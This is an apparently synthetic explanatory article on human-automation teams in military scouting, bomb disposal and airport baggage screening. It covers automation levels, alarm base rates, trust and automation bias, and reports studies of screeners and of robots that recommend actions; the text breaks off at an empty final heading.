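# Human-automation teams in reconnaissance, bomb disposal and threat identification

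## What a human-automation team is, and how the work is divided

A human-automation team consists of one or more people and one or more automated systems that depend on each other to complete a task. Armies, bomb squads and security agencies use such teams to scout ground an enemy may hold, make explosives safe, and pick out the dangerous object or person among many harmless ones. In each of these tasks, a mistake by the person or the machine can kill someone. The machine may be a remote-controlled robot, a detector that sounds an alarm, or software that recommends what to do next.

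In their survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use "human-machine teaming" for any partnership of people and machines with a shared objective, and "human-autonomy teaming" for partnerships in which the machines act independently in roles of their own. Much of the equipment now in use has little independence, as the following three scenes show.

*Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes an experimental platoon that the US Army set up at Fort Moore, Georgia, in 2023 to work out how infantry should fight alongside robots. Its equipment included four-legged robots, which soldiers steered by remote control. When a rifle platoon had to clear a building, the robot operators moved with the lead squad and told it what was behind a wall or up a flight of stairs. The Army's slogan for this is "No blood for first contact", meaning that a machine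 should meet the enemy before a person does. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Army plans to field its first regular platoons of this kind by 2027.

Bomb disposal technicians have worked in a similar way for much longer. Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 of them from the US military for *The Quiet Professional*. One team member drives a tracked or wheeled robot up to the suspected bomb, watches through its cameras and works its gripper from a distance. If the robot can't do the job, the team leader puts on a bomb suit and walks up to the device. An Army sergeant recalled devices where nobody knew what would happen if they pulled a part. The team had the robot pull it, since losing a robot was "much better than a human being".

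At an airport checkpoint, a security officer looks at an X-ray image of a bag and decides within seconds whether the bag is harmless, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. In a two-week trial in Las Vegas, which the trade magazine Airport Improvement covered, an algorithm also checked the scans and flagged those that might contain a threat. Such a flag is often a box around the suspicious object, much like the outline that software may draw around a vehicle in drone footage for an intelligence analyst. If the officer thinks the bag may contain a threat, a colleague searches it by hand and usually tests it for traces of explosive.

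### The stages and levels of automation

In all three scenes a machine helps and a person decides, but the machines help with different parts of the job. The usual way to describe the difference is to divide a task into four stages, as Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens did in 2000: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate any of these stages, each to a different degree. The table classifies the scenes by stage and degree of automation, and adds the detectors that screen checked luggage, where the work is divided differently again.

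| | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog in a building | Robot's camera, which a soldier steers | Soldiers | Squad leader | Soldiers |
| Bomb disposal robot | Robot's cameras, which a technician steers | Technicians | Team leader | Robot arm under remote control, or the team leader by hand |
| Checkpoint scanner with flagging software | Scanner | Software flags, officer interprets | Officer | Officers search the bag |
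| Checked-luggage detector | Scanner | Detection algorithm | Algorithm clears the bag or sends it to a screener, who rules on the alarm | Officers search the bags that the screener does not clear |

To describe the degree of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues adapted a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had drawn up for decisions. At the bottom, the person makes all the decisions and the computer at most carries them out, which roughly describes the bomb disposal robot. Over the next few steps, the computer lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. In the middle, it acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it decides and acts without consulting anyone. The other stages also range from low to high automation. In information gathering, for example, low automation points a camera where the operator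 wants it, while high automation filters out whatever the software rates as irrelevant before a person sees it.

People cope better with imperfect help at some stages than at others. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) cites evidence that automated gathering and analysis can improve on unaided human performance even when the automation is right only about 70 percent of the time. Imperfect help with decisions is harder to use well, because the person must accept or reject the machine's proposal and so needs a fairly accurate idea of how good the machine is. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) similarly concludes from earlier studies that automating decisions brings fewer benefits and more problems than automating the other stages.

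The two papers differ on the fourth stage, carrying out an action. The 2024 paper counts it among the safer things to automate, while the 2020 paper groups it with decisions. Both are probably right about different machines. A robot arm that closes when a technician presses a button is carrying out a human choice, but a weapon that fires on a target it has selected is not. The border between analysis and decision is also less firm than the grid makes it look. A flag on a bag is formally analysis, but for an officer with a few seconds per image, it works much like a recommendation to open the bag.

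*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes a deeper objection from Sidney Dekker and David Woods, that lists of levels wrongly suggest a designer can hand a function from a person to a machine without changing anything else. The Army's platoon supports their objection. Its ground section needed nine soldiers to run three ground vehicles (usually armed with machine guns), two robot dogs and two small drones. Commanders also took on the new work of managing batteries and radio frequencies. Riflemen in the lead platoon often opened fire too early, before the robots could draw the enemy's first shots. The grid is still useful for describing which part of a task a machine does, but it leaves out the work that the machine creates.

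### In, on and out of the loop

Military and legal writers mostly use a coarser vocabulary. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied a three-way version to weapons. A person is in the loop if the machine needs their approval for each action, on the loop if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if they have no part in individual actions. Human Rights Watch warned that a weapon with a human nominally on the loop is in effect an out-of-the-loop weapon if supervision is very limited.

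DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the terms. One complaint is that the label depends on which task one treats as the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of controlling its speed. The Air Force wants pilots to direct uncrewed "wingman" aircraft by calling plays, as a football coach does, and it is unclear whether calling the play puts the pilot in the loop for what the aircraft then does. The same difficulty arises with checked luggage, where the screener is in the loop for bags that set off the alarm and out of it for the rest.

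The other complaint is that the terms set no minimum for what the person contributes, so an officer who approves each alert without looking at it still counts as in the loop. Both complaints seem right, but the terms are now part of policy and public debate, and they do less harm if whoever uses them also says which action the loop covers.

### Four outcomes, and how rarely anyone learns which one occurred

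A detector, whether a person or a machine, can be right in two ways and wrong in two. When a bag contains a knife, stopping it is a hit and letting it through is a miss. When a bag is harmless, stopping it is a false alarm and letting it through is a correct rejection. Engineers describe explosives detectors in the same terms. A report by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California describes the machine's output as alarm or no alarm, each of which may be true or false.

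A team has two detectors, the machine and the human, so its performance depends on how their errors combine. A US National Academies committee that studied checked-luggage detectors distinguished two problems with false alarms: the machine wrongly sends a bag to a screener, and the screener then lacks the information to resolve the alarm correctly. Misses depend even more on which images the human examines. At the Las Vegas checkpoint, the officer examined every image and could still catch a threat that the software missed. With checked luggage, screeners examine only the bags that the detector flags, so they cannot catch a threat that it misses.

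The base rate is the share of inspected items or places that contain a threat. The positive predictive value is the probability that a threat is present when the alarm sounds. It can be low even for a good detector if the base rate is low enough.

Threats in these settings are rare or hidden, often both. Most screeners will rarely, if ever, see a real bomb, and the Army sends its robot dogs into what soldiers call dead space, the ground they cannot see from their position. Information is also scarce and poor. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* points out that nobody can predict how a passenger has packed a bag, and that anything too dense for X-rays shows up as plain black. A bomb technician sees the device through a video feed, and Carpenter notes that this makes it hard to judge where the robot is and whether it is stable.

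Technicians have little time to decide whether an object is a bomb or scrap. Mistaking a live bomb for scrap may kill the technician, while the opposite mistake keeps the team on an exposed road. Carpenter describes insurgents who watched disposal teams at work or used a device to lure them into sniper fire.

Screeners and bomb technicians may never find out about some of their mistakes. An officer who passes a bag with a knife in it will probably never hear about it. Airports address this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then tells the officer whether he or she caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners would otherwise go without frequent feedback on their detection because real threats are so rare. A bomb technician learns at once if a package judged harmless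 explodes, but may never learn that a package destroyed as a bomb was harmless, because the charge can also destroy the evidence of what was in it.

### Trust, and how it goes wrong

People get too little feedback to learn from results alone how good their machine is. How they use it depends a good deal on trust, meaning a person's expectation that the system will do its job when that person is exposed to the consequences. A technician shows trust by letting the robot's gripper take hold of a live device. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, separates trust from the behaviour that may follow from it. In the paper's example, an operator supervises an unmanned ground vehicle that is fleeing a pursuer, and does not know in detail how the vehicle makes its choices. The operator's willingness to depend on the vehicle is trust, and approving its plan is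 a trust-related behaviour. Such behaviour can also occur without trust, as when an officer opens every flagged bag because the rules say so but thinks the software is worthless.

Studies of alarms measure two kinds of behaviour, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alarm or recommendation, as when an officer opens a bag that the software has flagged. Reliance generally means depending on an automated system, but in alarm studies it means taking silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, as when a squad climbs the stairs because the robot has shown nothing at the top.

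Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. A technician with calibrated trust might rely on a robot's arm to lift a shell, but not on its camera to show a thin wire at dusk.

Automation bias means giving machine output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms, errors of omission and errors of commission. An officer who passes a bag with a visible knife because the software did not flag it makes an error of omission. An analyst who reports a missile launcher because of the on-screen label, when the picture shows a water tanker, makes an error of commission.

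Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes call for, as when the officer no longer examines unflagged images properly. Kahn and colleagues treat this loss of vigilance as part of automation bias. Keeping the two separate is useful because complacency can be observed before anything has gone wrong.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. For example, a screener might open a few bags that the software flagged, find them harmless, and ignore its flags from then on, even though they are more accurate than unaided judgement.

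All these terms compare what a person did with how accurate the machine was, so they are easy to misapply after an accident. Someone who follows a very accurate alarm will still sometimes be wrong, and one such error does not show bias. Likewise, one mistaken refusal to follow the alarm does not show aversion.

### Teammate or tool

People's expectations of a machine also depend on whether they see it as a tool or a teammate. Chen and colleagues write that machines must now act as effective teammates "rather than mere tools". Most of the technicians Carpenter interviewed, however, insisted that a robot is a tool. A young Army sergeant called it "an extension of my hands", but an Air Force technician said that robots "almost become like a team member". Crews named their robots, and after a bomb destroyed one in Iraq, a sign appeared at the base with its operator's name and the words "Why did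 you kill me?" Carpenter calls this wavering between tool and teammate the Robot Accommodation Dilemma.

In PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield*, Carpenter warned that a technician who felt attached to a robot might hesitate to use it. Her own interviews give this little support. Participants said that danger to the robot did not change their decisions, and at least one preferred to keep a familiar robot for the practical reason that each has quirks that take time to learn. But the interviews covered only 23 people, who were describing themselves and may not have noticed any hesitation.

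Misplaced expectations look like the larger problem. Each member of a bomb disposal team counts as an expert, and the leader wants to hear their views during the job. A human teammate who sees something odd will say so, but a remote-controlled robot only shows whatever its camera is pointed at. An operator who half expects a colleague's warning may be reassured when none comes. Thinking of the machine as a tool can also mislead once software does the analysis. A broken gripper is usually obvious, but when an algorithm overlooks a weapon, the screen looks the same as when it correctly finds nothing.

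## Threat alarms: how rare threats and false alarms shape what operators do

When threats are rare, most alarms from an automated threat detector are false, even if the detector is good, and it is nearly always correct when it stays silent. Its operator therefore learns little from either an alarm or silence. Operators adapt to this, sometimes by dismissing true alarms. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments with professional airport screeners.

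### From sensor to alarm

An airport scanner measures how strongly each part of a bag absorbs X-rays. Newer machines use computed tomography (CT), which produces an image that the screener can rotate and slice, according to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2020), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre for security screening. Software then estimates which materials are in the bag and scores how closely each region resembles an explosive. If a score exceeds a threshold chosen by the designers, the software raises an alarm. A person then checks the alarm by studying the image or searching the bag. Sonar systems for detecting sea mines and camera systems for detecting guns follow the same steps with different sensors.

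The scores of threats and harmless objects overlap. A bare explosive charge, without the battery, detonator and wires of a complete bomb, often looks like any other lump of organic material. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, therefore describes a detector by two quantities. Sensitivity is the distance between the average score of threats and the average score of harmless objects, relative to how widely the scores vary. The threshold is the score at which the alarm sounds. The usual measure of sensitivity is

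d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the scores carry no information. Raising d′ takes a better sensor or better software, whereas anyone with access to the settings can move the threshold, exchanging misses for false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

The chance that an alarm is true depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

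positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose that 10 bags in 10,000 contain a threat, and that a detector flags 90 percent of the threats and 5 percent of the harmless bags. It raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so only about 1.8 percent of its alarms are true. It also misses one threat, which is among the roughly 9,500 bags that set off no alarm.

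The next table shows what happens if the designers move the threshold of this imaginary detector. The numbers are averages, calculated by assuming that the scores of threats and harmless bags follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Threats flagged (of 10) | False alarms (of 9,990 harmless bags) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower | 9.9 | about 2,740 | 0.4% |
| As in the example | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
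| Higher | 7.3 | about 100 | 7% |
| Much higher | 4.3 | about 10 | 30% |

Even at the highest threshold, which misses more than half the threats, most alarms are false. Designers of security equipment usually prefer a low threshold because a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search.

For the same reason, an alarm with a low predictive value can still be worth acting on. In the example, the officers would search about 56 harmless bags for each threat they found. That is worthwhile if missing a threat is more than 56 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, as it plainly is for a bomb on an aircraft. But an officer who has searched 56 harmless bags in a row may doubt that the searches are worthwhile.

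Airports artificially raise the base rate of threats through threat image projection and covert tests. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021), these bring the share of X-ray images with real or simulated explosives to between 1 and 2 percent. At 1 percent, the imaginary detector's predictive value would be about 15 percent if it also flagged the simulated threats. The tests give officers feedback on their own detection and can also make the machine's alarms more believable.

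### Crying wolf, and the effect of misses

People who have experienced many false alarms respond less to the next one. Psychologists call this drop in compliance the cry-wolf effect. Misses instead reduce reliance, so an operator who knows that a detector misses threats will keep checking the raw images or gauges while it is silent.

Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance with a system's alarms and reliance on its silence. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), he found signs that users' trust in a warning system has these two dimensions. He then analysed how people ought to respond in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and reliance on how often silence is correct. By that standard, someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast, but has never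 missed a fire, should doubt its alarms and still trust its silence.

People's compliance with alarms and their reliance on an alarm's silence are not fully independent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students did a joystick tracking task while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect alarm, and the rest had an alarm that was right in only 60 percent of 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. For one group, the imperfect alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. For another, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

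False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students who had false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings (d′ of 2.04) than those whose alarm missed failures (2.61) or those with no aid (3.03). They also tracked worse than students with the perfect alarm in the seconds before anything had happened, evidently because they were checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though it had never missed a failure. False alarms had reduced both reliance and compliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

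This asymmetry might arise because a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid tended to miss collisions or to give false alarms, but participants complied more with the aid that was prone to misses and relied more on the one that was prone to false alarms, much as Meyer's analysis would predict.

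That does not settle the matter, since *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) cites evidence that people neglect an aid prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses, even when the two kinds of error look alike. The drone aids were also only 70 percent reliable, according to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation by one of the researchers that calls error rates of about 30 percent unrealistically high.

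A study of underwater mine detection also suggests that operators may be unable to recognise a false alarm. Sonar images of the seabed are cluttered and mines are rare. Knocton (2020) explains in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System* that mine-recognition software usually has a low threshold and so produces many false alarms. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada had 50 students judge 340 sonar images. The students gave a first impression, saw advice from the software and from a supposed human partner, and then gave a final answer. The software was wrong in about 31 percent of trials for every student, but most of its errors were false alarms for half the students and misses for the rest.

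Trust in the software declined over the session regardless of the false-alarm rate. However, students whose software gave fewer false alarms trusted their partner more, and only they grew more confident in themselves. The students received no feedback during the main task, so many may have taken a false alarm for a mine they had failed to see. Mine hunters at sea often get no feedback either, unlike the students in the gauge experiment, whose screen flashed green or red after each trial. These findings are about the trust students reported, so they don't show how far students followed the advice. Operators at sea seem wary for other reasons too. According to *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), mine-warfare operators still hardly accept recognition software that performs nearly as well as human experts, because they cannot see how it reaches its decisions.

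### When a poor aid is worse than none

If false alarms can make people perform worse than they would unaided, designers need to know how reliable an aid must be to help. The usual answer is about 70 percent correct, which Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon published in 2007. They took 35 comparisons of aided and unaided performance from 16 studies and scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly harmed or done neither. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 63 to 77 percent.

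In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) re-examined the estimate for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They measured effect sizes instead of statistical significance and excluded studies without a proper unaided comparison. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the crossing point moved only slightly, to 65 percent, but its confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent.

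The evidence for any crossing point was weak. Only two of the 12 studies contained a result in which the aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. One was the published version of Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, where the worst alarm sounded in 80 percent of the trials without a failure. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point. They also found no reliable link between an aid's predictive value and its benefit, although the studies differed so much in their tasks and participants that a link would have been hard to detect.

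For rare threats, the 70 percent rule has a more basic defect, because overall reliability mostly measures how the detector handles harmless items. The imaginary baggage detector is right about 95 percent of the time, well above the 70 percent threshold, yet 98 percent of its alarms are false. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time. Rein and colleagues had a similar problem with the aircraft software, which passed their 65 percent threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored and failed if they counted none.

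An aid can do harm only if people use it. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. The reliability below which an aid is worse than none therefore depends partly on the operator's habits. A screener who trusts only their own judgement would perform about the same with a good detector as with a bad one.

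### What airport screeners do with explosives alarms

Professional screeners differ from students in training and experience, and their errors matter in practice. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 of them on a simulated checkpoint. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives, while software framed areas that might contain explosive material. The researchers simulated three detectors, which CASRA describes in its newsletter.

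| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to machines then in use | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners followed was close to the share that were true, but they did not always follow the true ones. They cleared most of the false alarms, but with the first detector they also dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which they found hard to recognise. They did much better with complete bombs, finding 79 to 88 percent, and were confident enough in their own judgement there that the software added little.

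The predictive values in this experiment were higher than they would be at an actual checkpoint. If 1 to 2 percent of images there contain real or simulated explosives, the first detector's predictive value would be about 4 to 8 percent. CT scanners should do better, and manufacturers and airports expect false-alarm rates below 5 percent. But at the same threat rate, a machine with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms would still have a predictive value of only about 15 to 26 percent. If operators' compliance with alarms keeps following predictive value, better machines will reduce the cry-wolf effect but not eliminate it.

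Harder images make the problem worse. In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), the same team hid bombs, guns and knives in laptops and other electronic devices. They recruited 100 certified screeners and analysed the results of 98. One group saw the devices in separate trays with no aid, a second saw them in trays with a detector's alarms, and a third saw them inside packed bags with the alarms. The detector flagged 75 percent of the bombs and gave false alarms on 9 percent of the images without a bomb. Screeners knew these rates, had practised with feedback and had 15 seconds per image, a limit that many airports use.

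Screeners dismissed 42 percent of the true alarms for trays and 54 percent for packed bags. Overall, they found about half of the bombs in trays and about 40 percent of those in bags, although the detector had flagged 75 percent. But they also followed only 13 percent of the false alarms for trays and 8 percent for bags, so passengers would have faced far fewer needless searches than if screeners had followed every alarm. Screeners' answers to a questionnaire about trust in the detector did not predict whether they followed it.

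Screeners also missed most of the bombs that the detector had not flagged, 60 percent in trays and 82 percent in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute this to screeners relying too much on the absence of an alarm, but their results could also mean that the bombs were mostly just hard to see. Screeners without any aid found fewer bombs in trays than the aided group did, so they too missed about half or more. The study had no unaided group for packed bags, so it is impossible to tell how many of those misses came from difficulty and how many from reliance.

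Alarms can also distract screeners from real threats. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when software marks a harmless object as a possible explosive while a gun or knife lies elsewhere in the same bag. They tested 112 screeners and analysed data from 99. For one group, all the wrong explosives alarms fell on bags without weapons; for another, they all fell on bags with a gun or knife; and a third group had a mixture. Screeners found about 8 percentage points fewer knives when some or all of the wrong alarms fell on bags with weapons, possibly because they judged the marked object harmless and stopped searching. Nearly a quarter of the bags contained a prohibited item, far more than at a real checkpoint, and Huegli and colleagues expect the distraction to be worse where weapons are rarer.

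The same experiment showed no sign of the cry-wolf effect for bombs. Screeners in every group found at least 90 percent of them, including most of the ones the detector missed. Conditions were favourable, since trained screeners could recognise the bombs and 60 percent of the alarms were true. Screeners apparently ignore true alarms mainly when both few alarms are true and they cannot verify the alarm from the image.

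Airports can prevent screeners from dismissing alarms by sending every flagged bag straight to a search. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested screeners from two international airports and compared this arrangement with two others, in which screeners judged the alarms on screen or worked without automation. Automatic referral led to the best detection but also to slightly more false alarms. The software helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, while it helped those with less than a year in the job with complete bombs too.

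Referral works better partly because the second officer can open the bag or test it for traces of explosive, while a screener who doubts an alarm can only look again at the image that produced it. The obstacle is the number of searches. CASRA calls searching 20 percent of bags impractical, but cites simulations in which airports could handle 5 percent without extra staff. Most countries that use these detectors for cabin baggage already refer flagged bags automatically. Where airports leave the decision to screeners, CASRA recommends clearly instructing them to refer every flagged bag if fewer than half of the alarms are true.

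### Hold baggage and cabin baggage

CASRA notes that automated explosives detection is standard for hold baggage and increasingly common for cabin baggage, but the screener's job differs between the two. Hold baggage screeners see only the bags that the machine flags, so no one would look at about 9,500 of the 10,000 bags in the illustration. The screeners could clear false alarms, but each true alarm they dismissed would push the hit rate below the machine's 90 percent. That is a strong reason to keep the threshold low and give screeners good ways to resolve alarms.

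At the cabin checkpoint, officers see every image, in part because an explosives detector isn't built to find guns and knives. Their chance of catching a bomb that the machine missed depends on the threat. Screeners in the 2025 experiment caught most of the unflagged bombs, but those in the 2022 experiment missed most of the ones hidden in electronics. Officers also get little encouragement from experience to keep looking. In the illustration, only one unflagged bag in about 9,500 contains anything dangerous, and people who monitor for rare events tend to lose vigilance.

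Software that recognises guns, knives and other prohibited items is now on sale. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* suggested in 2022 that airports might eventually combine it with explosives detection and clear some cabin bags automatically. Officers would then have fewer harmless images to look at, but nobody would check the bags that the software cleared.

### A false gun alarm at a school

Weapon detection has also spread to places where a false alarm can have worse consequences than a bag search. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert software analysing security-camera footage at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a 16-year-old student's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. Police officers arrived with weapons drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him.

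The police came even though people had already checked the alarm and correctly found that it was false. In a letter to families, the principal wrote that the school district's security department had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal still reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.

Guns appear so rarely on school cameras that most alarms from any gun-detection system are likely to be false. Airports handle this by acting on every alarm, but that approach does not suit schools, where acting on an alarm may send armed officers to a teenager. A school has to rely on someone reviewing the image, and on everyone who received a false alarm learning promptly that it was false.

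## Reconnaissance: robots that scout ahead and recommend

When an airport alarm sounds, the officer has to work out what to do next. The software behind a scouting robot can recommend an action, such as entering a building at once or sending in an armoured vehicle first. The person then has to judge both how likely a threat is and how much time the precaution is worth, and sensible people may disagree about the latter. Researchers have studied this mostly with a computer game in which a soldier and several robots search a town. Studies with real soldiers are fewer and harder to interpret.

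### The search task

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a mission of 40 sites, any of which may hide armed gunmen. The same steps recur at each site:

1. A drone scans the site and reports the probability of a threat.
2. A recommender program combines the scan with background information that the participant does not have, and recommends for or against sending in an armoured robot.
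3. The participant sees the drone's report, the recommendation and the average search time with and without the armoured robot, and decides.
4. The armoured robot takes about 15 seconds to deploy and prevents any injury. Going straight in is faster, but the soldier loses 5 points of health if there is a gunman inside.
5. The participant learns whether there was a threat and rates his or her trust in the recommender on a slider from 0 to 100.

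Machines therefore help gather information, analyse it and carry out the decision, but only the participant decides. Threats are far more common than in baggage screening. In one of these experiments, which *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail, 23 of the 40 sites had threats. A warning is usually worth taking seriously, and the hard part is deciding whether protection is worth the wait.

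### When to send the armoured robot

Going straight in costs nothing if the site is empty and an injury if it is not, so its average cost is the threat probability times the cost of an injury. Sending the armoured robot costs the same delay either way. The soldier should therefore send it when

threat probability × cost of injury > cost of delay

or, put differently, when the threat probability exceeds the cost of delay divided by the cost of injury.

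Those costs depend on the person. In their simulations, Bhat and colleagues give an injury and a delay the same basic cost of 10, then multiply each by a personal weight. The two weights add up to 1. Suppose Ana weights injury at 0.8 and delay at 0.2. Her costs are then 8 for an injury and 2 for a delay, so she should send the robot whenever the threat probability is above 25 percent. Ben's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so his costs are 6 and 4, and his threshold is 67 percent.

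| Threat probability | Ana: average injury cost against delay cost | Ben: average injury cost against delay cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 against 2: go straight in | 0.6 against 4: go straight in |
| 40% | 3.2 against 2: send the robot | 2.4 against 4: go straight in |
| 90% | 7.2 against 2: send the robot | 5.4 against 4: send the robot |

At 40 percent they should decide differently, and neither is making a mistake. Below 25 percent or above 67 percent, they should make the same decision despite their different priorities.

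The rule works well only if the numbers that go into it are accurate. If the drone reports 40 percent when the true figure is 20 percent, Ana will send the robot needlessly. If the armoured robot prevented only half of all injuries, both thresholds would double, to 50 percent for Ana and to more than 100 percent for Ben. Ben should then never wait for the robot. The harm from delay may also change during a mission, since 15 seconds matter more to a squad that is running out of time.

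### Robots that learn a person's priorities

No single recommendation suits both Ana and Ben at 40 percent, so Bhat and Shi tested software that estimates a person's weights. The method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that would explain people's choices. The software starts with a range of possible weights and, after each choice, raises the probability of the weights that make that choice likely. For example, someone who goes straight in despite a 60 percent threat probably gives time a lot of weight.

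One complication is that people may follow a recommendation because they trust the recommender, whatever they would have done on their own. The software assumes that

probability of following = t + (1 − t) × q

where t is trust on a scale from 0 to 1 and q is the probability that the person would have chosen the same action unaided. With trust of 0.6 and a q of 0.3, the person follows the recommendation 72 percent of the time.

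Under this formula, if trust is 0.9, a person who privately favours the recommended action (q = 0.9) follows it 99 percent of the time, and a person who privately opposes it (q = 0.1) still follows it 91 percent of the time. Because their choices look almost the same, the software learns least about the people who trust it most, except on the rare occasions when they refuse.

The experiments compared three recommenders. The first had fixed weights and assumed that the participant shared them. The second estimated the participant's weights to predict how the participant would respond, but based its recommendations on its own weights. The third adopted the participant's weights. Participants were students at the University of Michigan, and each completed one mission with each recommender. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the software began with a good estimate of typical weights,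 which the researchers had derived from earlier players. In the second, with 24 students, it began by treating all weights as equally likely.

| Experiment and recommender | Average trust (0 to 1) | Recommendations followed (of 40) | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed weights | 0.73 | 36.0 | 61 |
| 1, learned weights but kept its own | 0.71 | 35.3 | 60 |
| 1, adopted the person's weights | 0.72 | 36.0 | 56 |
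| 2, fixed weights | 0.42 | 28.2 | 46 |
| 2, learned weights but kept its own | 0.45 | 28.7 | 49 |
| 2, adopted the person's weights | 0.65 | 35.6 | 52 |

With a good starting estimate, adapting to the individual made almost no difference. Students were somewhat less willing to rely on the adaptive recommender than on the fixed one, perhaps because its changes made it harder to predict. Without a starting estimate, adaptation greatly increased trust and agreement. Students also found the mission less frustrating and thought they had done better. However, performance, which combined remaining health and time according to each student's stated priorities, did not differ significantly between recommenders in either experiment.

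Bhat and colleagues suggest that the participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and made similar choices whichever recommender they had. Participants agreed with the adaptive recommender because it recommended what they would have done anyway. That reduced their workload, but a recommender that always agrees with people does not protect them from their own mistakes.

The second experiment also probably made the adaptive recommender look better than it was. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier run with 12 students, in which the fixed weights were set from the same uninformed starting point, which on average gives injury and delay equal weight. With the costs used above, equal weights mean a threshold of 100 percent, so the software would have little reason to recommend the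 armoured robot even if the drone reported a 90 percent threat. If the second experiment had similar settings, students were comparing a recommender that learned to advise caution with two that kept advising the soldier to go in unprotected. The results are good evidence that people distrust advice that clashes with their priorities, but weaker evidence that software must learn each person's priorities, because a sensible fixed setting did just as well in the first experiment.

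It is also unclear whose priorities a military robot should adopt. A tired soldier may prefer speed when the squad leader does not, and Bhat and colleagues accept that a person's own values may not be the best ones for the task. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, question whether robots on high-risk missions can align their values by themselves. They would leave that responsibility with people, including the team on the ground, commanders and politicians. For example, if a robot watching a building comes across a civilian who needs evacuating, it should refer the choice to a human teammate. Such conflicts can also damage trust. Hunt (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, found this when a robot in a firefighting game declined to help a player immediately.

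### How trust changes from one site to the next

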